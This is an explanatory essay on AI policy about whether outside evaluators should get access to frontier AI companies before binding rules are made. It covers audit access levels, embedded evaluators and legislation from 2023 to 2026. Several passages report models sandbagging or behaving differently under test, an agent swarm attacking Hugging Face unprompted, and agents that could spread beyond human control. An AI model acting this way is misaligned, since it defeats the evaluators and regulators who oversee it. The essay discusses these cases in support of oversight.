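# Should evaluators get access to AI companies before regulation, or does access only make regulation more precise?

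## What evaluator access is and how the question of order arose

Evaluator access is what an outside assessor may see and do at an AI company, from querying a finished model to reading internal records and watching training. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that want to regulate these companies disagree about whether to gather information or make rules first. On the information-first view, a regulator needs detailed, verified information from inside the companies before making binding rules. On the rules-first view, a government should make binding rules now and refine them as information arrives.

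Suppose a regulator must decide how many weeks outside testers should have with a new model before its developer may release it. The regulator has only the developer's own report, in which the company says its tests found no severe danger. From that report, the regulator can't tell how thoroughly the company tested or what another week of testing would find.

In practice, the access periods are short. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days of access to the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Someone who favors rules first would write the 20 days into law this year and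 change the number later. Those who want more information first would answer that 20 days may be far too short for a model that behaves differently when tested, and a waste for a model that offers nothing beyond what a search engine does.

### Levels of access

The shallowest form of access is permission to query a finished model, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls black-box access. The assessor runs standard test sets, tries to get around the model's safeguards through conversation, and uses search programs to find prompts that make it fail. A single dangerous answer proves that the model can produce it, but even a thousand harmless answers are much weaker evidence that it can't, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.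 A developer that knows the tests in advance can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Results are less reliable still if the model sandbags, meaning it performs below its ability when tested. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, pointed out that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had described its own setup for testing OpenAI's o3 model as not robust to sandbagging.

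*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries yield concrete evidence about the particular system and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because a minimum can also be insufficient. Queries alone would still help the regulator with the single report by providing some verification, meaning that someone other than the company had checked its claims.

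Access to a model's internals covers its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes from a particular input) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the result). Casper and colleagues call partial access of this kind grey-box and full access white-box. With gradients, an assessor can calculate an attack that someone limited to queries would have to search for. Permission to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) lets the assessor check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

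Access to a model's internals also provides some evidence that a harmful behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assessor worried that a model panders to its users' politics. An assessor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with access to internals can test whether the model's representations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones at all. If they do not, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were still imperfect in 2024. They also described interfaces through which an assessor could run these analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, which would partly address the companies' worry about theft.

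Evaluators can also get access to documents and staff, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. It includes training data, source code, deployment details and the findings of the company's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places it outside the black-box to white-box sequence, because an assessor may have the training records but no view of the model's internals, or the reverse. In the testing case, this access is mainly useful for revealing gaps in the company's report. An assessor who has read the internal results can see which dangers the company never tested for and spend the available days on those. Access to training data can matter just as much, since outside researchers have found child-abuse material that earlier users of widely used datasets had overlooked.

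An embedded evaluator works inside the company continuously, with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company to giving a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their work would cover training processes as well as finished models. Embedded evaluators can notice if the company switches off a safeguard for a month or cuts a test short to meet a launch date. They are also present during training, a period that a test before release misses. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often use models internally and try them out on a small scale before releasing them widely, so a model could have a significant impact before its release.

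Some proposals combine these forms of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It takes up a phrase in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information about them, and time. Time matters because an assessor may well learn less from four days with the weights than from a month of queries.

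### The dial, and what information is for

A government that has chosen a rule still has to decide how strict to make it. That setting, the dial, might be the length of required testing, the threshold at which duties begin, or the permitted pace of development. For example, California now gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and a state panel recommended moving that dial to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

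Thresholds work in the same way. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House, would cover only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, can also be adjusted. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency hold companies to limits on capability growth, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

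A blunt rule is based on little information and treats safe and dangerous cases alike. An example would be requiring twenty business days of testing for every model above a compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which duties begin. A precise rule is stricter where measured risk is higher. Anderljung and colleagues sketched such a rule in 2023. Under it, a developer's permission to release a model would depend on the results of a risk assessment, which could lead to free release, release with safeguards, or no release.

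Information can help the regulator in the testing case in three ways. It can show whether a rule is needed, which depends on whether models pose a danger that testing would catch. It can show how strict the rule should be, for instance by revealing how many faults testers find in a third week that they missed in the first two. And it can show whether the company obeys the rule, including whether it released the model the testers examined.

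Each use depends on a different kind of access. Evidence that regulation is needed can emerge without any evaluator inside the company. For example, Broadband Breakfast reported that two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Evidence about how strict rules should be comes from running tests and comparing the results. Evaluators need at least to be able to query the model, and the work goes faster if they can see the company's internal results. For many rules, evidence of compliance comes from the company's records, staff and daily practice.

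The claim that access only makes regulation more precise means that access only helps a regulator decide how strict a rule should be. People who make this claim accept that a poorly informed regulator will get the strictness wrong, but they assume that a rule is clearly needed and that the regulator can check compliance by other means. Someone who doubts either assumption can agree with them about strictness and still want evaluators to get access before regulation.

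### Three senses of "precondition"

People who call access a precondition of regulation may mean that without access a regulator cannot choose a rule, cannot enforce one, or cannot win agreement to one.

The usual reason for the claim about choosing, given by Anderljung and colleagues, is that regulators who do not understand the technology may aim at the wrong targets or do unintended harm. That is a good reason to want information, but it does not make information a precondition for choosing. The regulator in the testing case can choose 20 business days with only the company's report, though it might choose badly. Choosing becomes much harder when the regulator cannot define what it wants to limit. For example, a cap on the growth of capabilities cannot be written without some agreed measure of capability.

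The case that regulation needs access is stronger for enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues held that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, and that regulators may need powers to investigate sites and require audits. How much information they need depends on the rule. Testers know whether they had their 20 days, but outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept to a limit on how much AI research it hands over to its own models. Amodei's argument for embedded evaluators is mainly about enforcement, since he calls them the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

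Agreement on limits is a political matter. A company has little reason to accept a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals observe it too, and the same is true of governments. Legislators also need persuading. Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (June 2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Findings from inside the companies might change that attitude, though a public accident might change it faster.

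Casper and colleagues noted that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. A law that makes companies admit evaluators is itself regulation, so the disagreement is about whether rules that open a company to inspection should come before rules that limit what it may train or release.

### From regulatory visibility to the bills of November 2026

Early proposals were mainly for "regulatory visibility", meaning a government's ability to see how companies develop AI. By late 2026, many bills combined inspection with the power to stop a model.

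- **2023:** Anderljung and colleagues called for disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection to give regulators visibility, alongside safety standards and ways to enforce them.
- **October 2023:** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government, a duty that ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
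- **2025:** The European Union's code of practice asked signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access.
- **September 2025:** California's legislature passed SB 53, which made the largest AI companies disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* described it.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and days later House members published a draft bill with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
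- **July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, with independent audits and a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarised it.
- **September 2026:** Amodei published his plan for embedded evaluators.
- **September 2026:** California's governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported.
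- **29 September 2026:** Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator.
- **Early November 2026:** Law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), described a draft that Anthropic had shared with Congress, under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review developers and only a federal judge could halt a model.
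- **18 November 2026:** California's government recommended state-set standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and emergency shutdown powers, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave more protective state laws in force.
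- **November 2026:** Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recorded; the draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Few of the people behind these proposals argue directly about which should come first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) came closest when it criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". It objected that the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. This objection concerns missing science as much as missing access, although evaluators may need access to develop the methods. Anderljung and colleagues had touched on the same problem three years earlier. They thought governments could support standards and consider increasing visibility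 straight away, reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, and warned against both rushing regulation and moving too slowly.

The rest of the dispute has to be inferred from what people propose to do first. Amodei lists evaluators first but adds that his steps need not follow a strict order. California's recommendations put standards and testing in one package. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues noted. The Secretary would therefore have the draft's bluntest power before most of the measures needed to use it precisely.

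Delay also creates problems for the information-first side. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Rules can also affect the quality of the information. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan expects strong legal requirements to prevent testing for show, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the same outlet that companies tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

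## The case for obtaining information before making rules

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* says that AI companies have grown more secretive as they have grown more powerful, and asks whether political leaders can develop the necessary policies "when they know so little about AI". California and the European Union have both regulated AI companies while seeing little of what happens inside them, so the title is too strong if read literally. The more defensible claim is that rules made this way tend to fail, and its supporters give four reasons. A regulator that can't see inside the companies may regulate the wrong thing. It can't enforce a rule if it can't tell when a company breaks it. An early law may lock in a poor measure. And a rule that works badly may lose the regulator support that it will need later.

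### Aiming at the wrong target

Anderljung and colleagues warned that uninformed regulators may aim at the wrong targets, and they had trouble specifying a target themselves. They defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities, but conceded that this definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues give an example in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. In 2010, a company announced what its chief executive called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and newspapers warned that amateurs might soon build viruses at home. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute, found that most of these amateurs were still learning the basics of biotechnology.

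Guha and colleagues saw the same pattern in the alarm about language models and biological weapons. In a widely reported exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which named four possible pandemic pathogens and described how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information by browsing Wikipedia, so they thought it unclear how much danger the models added. If the main obstacles to making a weapon are getting laboratories and raw materials, licensing language models would be what they call a regulatory mismatch, because it would restrict a widely used technology without making the weapon much harder to build.

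They then examined the four most common American proposals and found difficulties with each.

| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for the agency | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Staff need the expertise to identify and verify what matters | Heavy burdens on some companies for little benefit |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Sheer volume, evasion, coordination with other agencies | Less independent evaluation |
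| Licensing | Standards are hard to define without knowing how people will use a system | Supervision and enforcement | Protection for established companies |
| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to find | Keeping auditors independent | High cost |

Disclosure and auditing are ways of getting information, but a regulator that knows too little to write a good safety rule may also know too little to ask for the right documents. The mismatch argument therefore also counts against some information-first proposals. Guha and colleagues still recommended that the government start by closing gaps in its knowledge, for instance with a system for reporting harmful events and oversight of outside auditors.

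Later events partly support this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. By 2026, cyberattack was the danger that had become clear, and he still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". A law confined to biology would have missed this first serious case, but one that required broader testing could have caught it, since Anderljung and colleagues had already listed offensive cyber abilities as a danger in 2023.

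Legislatures can also regulate without choosing the target in advance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation, in which a company must identify its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan under human oversight. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that legislatures have difficulty turning legal requirements into technical ones. They would make companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, which would do that technical work. Under either scheme, the legislature can act before it knows which danger is worst, but someone still needs access to judge whether a company's plan is serious.

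The wrong-target argument therefore only weakly supports the claim that access is a precondition for choosing rules, because a poorly informed regulator should avoid narrow rules but can still impose broad duties.

### Rules whose breach nobody can see

The argument about enforcement is stronger. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether governments could regulate frontier AI the way the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Under the FDA's method, which they call approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The need for approval in turn gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to test in the way the regulator prefers.

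This works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model may change whenever someone fine-tunes it or builds it into a larger system, and each change can alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval.

Drug regulators can also measure the risks they care about. They know to look for liver damage, how to detect it, and how to estimate its probability. But nobody has a full list of what might go wrong with frontier AI, and testers tend to examine scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

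Finally, it's hard to develop a drug in secret. Any drug under study in the United States must be registered with the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside scientists all see parts of the work. An AI company can train a model, modify it and use it internally with no outsider present. Keeping a model unreleased is also less safe than shelving a drug that failed its trials, because a thief who copies the model can run it.

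Enforcement also requires staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found no similar degree of oversight for AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to hold companies to their promises. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for the new drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An AI regulator that relied on the companies' own reports would probably do worse.

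Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. He cites banking as a precedent, because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

But much of the visibility in drug regulation came from regulation itself, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Trials are easy to observe partly because the law requires registration. Regulated companies also set up compliance departments, whose reports make the companies easier to watch. In AI, some visibility doesn't depend on the developer, since a company that rents out computing power may notice a large training run that the developer never reported.

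The European Union has used a binding rule to get information in this way. Article 55(1)(c) of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes such duties as particularly valuable because they help ensure that regulators can enforce the rest of the law. It also warns that the duty depends on one definition and that its legal scope is uncertain. If the rule is vague, providers may report few incidents.

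So regulators need inside information to enforce at least approval rules and limits on what a company does internally. But enforcement doesn't require access before the law passes. The regulator needs access by the day it starts enforcing the rule, which may be a year or more after the legislature votes, and the same law can provide it.

### Fixing a poor measure in law

Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about how it will handle more capable models, offers some evidence for obtaining information before making rules. Amodei wrote that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, unimportant requirements are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He says this has happened several times.

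The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, and it comes from an executive whose company the law would bind. His example also suggests that access would not solve the problem. Anthropic had complete access to its own models and staff when it wrote those lists, but it still chose badly because it was trying to predict models that did not yet exist. It could fix its mistakes because it was free to rewrite the lists. Amodei's point is that legislatures find this much harder. Anderljung and colleagues similarly warned that premature government action could lead to ossification, and they wanted technical experts to help update the requirements regularly.

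Poor measurement can mislead a government about whether it needs a rule at all. While Washington was debating whether to slow AI development, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argued in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* for a standardized, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warned that a basic measurement problem threatened new incident-reporting duties in the European Union and several American states. A count of incidents doesn't give a rate. If reports double while use triples, each use has become safer, but someone who sees only the count will conclude the opposite.

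A verified record of harms would help a regulator decide how strict to be about harms that happen often, but it would help much less with a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The danger is what Carpenter and Ezell, borrowing the term, call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

The history of American drug law suggests that a weak first rule need not be permanent. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. In the 1930s it required review before sale, and in 1962 it required proof that a drug works. Each step drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics that nobody could have written into the first law. But the changes took 56 years, and crises as well as science, to bring about, and AI regulators are unlikely to have that long.

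Waiting to regulate can also produce bad rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how American officials restricted AI models in June 2026 without a law made for the purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulation of such stopgaps "regulatory debt", and they want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing and transparency.

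The risk of locking in a poor measure matters when choosing one, but it matters mostly for how a law is drafted. A legislature can put the aim in the statute and let an agency set and revise the measure. The exception is a cap on capability growth, which needs an agreed measure from the start.

### Losing support for later rules

A law that burdens companies and prevents nothing gives its opponents an example to use against the next law. Guha and colleagues thought that regulation that ignores feasibility would be cosmetic at best and would backfire at worst. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the AI entrepreneur and professor Oren Etzioni told Schlott he was terrified of what the democratic process does when it sets out to "regulate something that we don't understand", especially when it acts out of fear. He still agreed that AI should be regulated.

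The events of 2026 provide little support for this argument. The restrictions of June were improvised and short-lived, and should therefore have discredited further attempts at regulation. Yet by December Ramzanali and Lenhart were describing a growing chorus of people who wanted to rein in the industry. This is only one case, though, and the restrictions may have ended too soon for many people to resent them.

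Some people who favour AI worry about regulating it too late. Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* reports the argument of a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that regulation is inevitable and that delay will only make policy worse. He wants the industry's friends to accept moderate guardrails before panic takes over. If he is right, a moderate law passed early does more for a regulator's standing than a well-informed law passed after a disaster.

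This is the only one of the four arguments that concerns winning agreement. Findings from inside the companies could help, because a legislator who distrusts both the companies and their critics may believe an independent evaluator. But access is only one way to persuade people, and it does not seem to have been the decisive one for Amodei.

### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might become very dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. A detailed law written then would probably have created pointless work and missed the main risks.

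Anthropic therefore settled on transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. If the risks became clearer, legislators could use that evidence to write rules aimed at the worst of them. For this reason, the company supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, a similar bill in Illinois.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside his essay. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had convinced him that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, including to banks and critical infrastructure.

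He had planned for transparency laws to produce that evidence. Instead, his company learned what the model could do because it had built it, and the essay doesn't credit any report filed under those laws. The laws were new, so this is a weak test of them, but it suggests that a government that waits for disclosures may learn of a danger when the developer chooses to announce it.

Amodei's view changed again within three months. In September he gave two reasons for pacing. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which was speeding up progress, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that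 time, and he compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a different kind of information-first argument, in which slowing down is worthwhile only once researchers can use the extra time to learn something.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. By then he was asking for access and binding limits in the same law.

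### When is enough known?

Amodei's changes of mind show that the information-first view often lacks a stopping rule, which is a test, set in advance, for when a regulator knows enough to act. Without one, anyone who dislikes a proposed rule can ask for another study, which is why supporters of early rules complain that calls for evidence cause delay.

Amodei's test for the transparency years was whether the risks became more definite and their shape clearer. He did not say how definite they had to be or who would judge. When he decided the time had come, he also worried that policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. In the same essay, he reserved even tougher measures for a time when AI might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", adding, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September, he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

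He may well have been right to move so fast, given what happened over the summer. But his test is of little use to a legislature that, by his own account, can take several years to act. If a law takes two years to pass and come into force, legislators need to ask whether the danger will be clear in two years, because if they wait until it is clear, the law will come two years late.

Anderljung and colleagues set two conditions for licensing: evidence of a potential for large-scale harm, and signs that other kinds of regulation are inadequate. Both require judgment, but an official who refuses to act can at least say which one is missing.

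Guha and colleagues take a more practical approach by asking two questions about each proposal. Is compliance reasonably likely to reduce the harm at a feasible cost? Is compliance possible at all? Companies may be unable to comply with a duty to watermark all AI-written text, since experts dispute whether anyone can do it reliably. They could easily comply with a duty to give testers 20 business days, because they would only have to wait. A regulator can arrange a few longer tests to find out whether the 20 days would reduce harm.

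The conditions that Carpenter and Ezell drew from drug regulation could serve as a checklist for approval rules. They said that frontier AI might meet the conditions later, even if it did not in 2024. They also warned that a government that learns step by step may suffer an accident so severe that it has no good way to recover, and a checklist does not solve that problem.

Some versions of the view would never lead to government regulation. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* starts from the need to know what can be regulated, but asserts that nobody in government can or should try to figure that out, so it recommends self-regulation. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) rejects the related idea that audits and assessments are sufficient by themselves. It argues that legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds give companies a reason to behave accountably, and that audits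 without such standards give them little reason to do so.

A workable stopping rule would need a question, a deadline and a default. The regulator in the testing case could announce that it will compare short and long tests on the next three major models, decide within a year, and impose the 20 days if it still lacks the results by then. The default matters most, because the companies control much of the evidence. If the regulator imposes nothing when results are missing, a company that dislikes the proposed rule has an incentive to keep the testers' visits short.

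## The case for making rules now and refining them later

A company that controls the evidence can keep a regulator waiting for it. Supporters of the rules-first view therefore think governments should regulate before they have all the information they need, rather than after, as the information-first view holds, since they learn much of it by regulating. Supporters expect the first rules to be rough, but think a rough rule now protects the public better than a careful one years later.

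### Rules worth having at any level of risk

People who doubt that AI is very dangerous and people who expect a catastrophe can both support any rule whose burden is so small that it would be worth having even if the lowest credible estimate of the risk were correct. A regulator can adopt such a rule without first settling which estimate is right.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of the technology can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules improve that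 understanding.

Their example is a law that makes developers register any system whose training exceeds a compute threshold. They agree with critics that computing power can be a poor guide to danger. But a badly placed threshold would at worst make some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, and the government would still see who is training what. For stricter rules, Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds only as a stopgap until agencies can evaluate risks well.

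They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, records of security measures and shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks.

Companies might object that all this is too burdensome, or that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only if policymakers found it persuasive. The reply about burdens works for the largest developers but is less convincing for a smaller company that crosses the threshold.

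The 20 days of testing are harder to justify in this way. They are formally a process rule, but they could delay a release for weeks. If the model is harmless, the company and its customers have lost that time for very little benefit. So a regulator who wants the 20 days still needs some reason to think the risk is substantial, as with any rule that delays or forbids something valuable.

### Information that companies give only under a duty

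In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft patched the faults but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on the decisions that led to them, although other researchers could have learned a lot from one.

An outside evaluator might have found those decisions in the company's records, but only if Microsoft had recorded them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can show a jury an engineer's worried email. Voluntary access doesn't solve this problem, because even an evaluator with an employee's access can't read a risk assessment that nobody wrote.

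A legal duty to write the assessment creates the record. Casper and colleagues propose giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, and letting courts compare a developer's precautions with those of its rivals. A company that took less care would be more likely to lose in court, so each would have a reason to match the others' precautions. This prediction could be wrong, because a company that fears lawsuits may fill the required documents with harmless generalities.

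Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar objection to Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators. He answered that the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent are in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, since he kept seeing ads for entry-level Anthropic jobs paying around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company's success.

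Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. But American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, so his example also shows that a legal duty is not enough when the company chooses and pays the people who check it. More broadly, he complained that Anthropic was setting the terms of its own supervision. He thought Amodei's proposals all benefited the company, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. A statute would stop the company from doing that, though it would not by itself close the pay gap.

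Evaluators also need someone who can act on what they find. In May 2026, the White House was considering a plan for officials to examine new models before release, without necessarily being able to block them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She had similar doubts about the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. She proposed instead a network of independent research institutes with their own computing power and money from government and philanthropy, which would also help with Karpf's question about pay.

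Hatheway is right that such a review isn't oversight, but it can still produce information that a legislature may act on. However, a company that would suffer no consequences for hiding faults has little reason to help reviewers find them, so the reviewers will probably find less.

### The cost of waiting

AI capabilities can change a lot in the years it takes a legislature to pass a law. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported both his warning and one from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. If Pachocki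 and Ball are right, a regulator who spends two years studying today's models may learn a great deal about systems that few people still use.

Waiting also produces the least evidence about the worst dangers. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those flights as one reason engineers neglected the warnings. A series of uneventful model releases could reassure a regulator in the same way, although it would provide little evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. By contrast, scientists predicted global warming and damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected them, and the predictions gave them a reason to look.

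A good reason to act early is that a government can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can undo a catastrophe or get back a model that thieves have copied. This reason is weaker if a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off within hours and a late decision may still be in time. Governments also find it hard to loosen a statute once agencies and companies have organised their work around it, so an early law needs a date on which the legislature must review it. The harm from waiting depends on how fast the danger grows.

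### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. He and several members of Congress objected that the bill dealt with future risks that nobody had yet observed. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that scientific understanding of AI's risks was limited, and that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence of the risks they address. They recommended more research, more transparency and better monitoring. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, commented that the subtext of such calls was to leave catastrophic risks alone until more was known.

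Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence favours inaction on problems that are hard to study. Researchers can easily find openly hateful statements in a model's answers and train the model not to make them, but they have more difficulty with subtler prejudice in the ideas a model associates with different groups of people. A policymaker who acts only on solid evidence would tend to neglect the subtler problem, even if it did more harm.

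The people who produce the evidence have interests of their own. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI research conference in 2023. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* has 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues also found that five of them had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

Casper and colleagues also pointed to the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science to cast doubt on the danger and then said there wasn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". To show how similar the language is, Casper and colleagues printed unsigned statements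 about tobacco from 1965, climate change from 1990 and AI from 2024, and invited readers to guess which was which.

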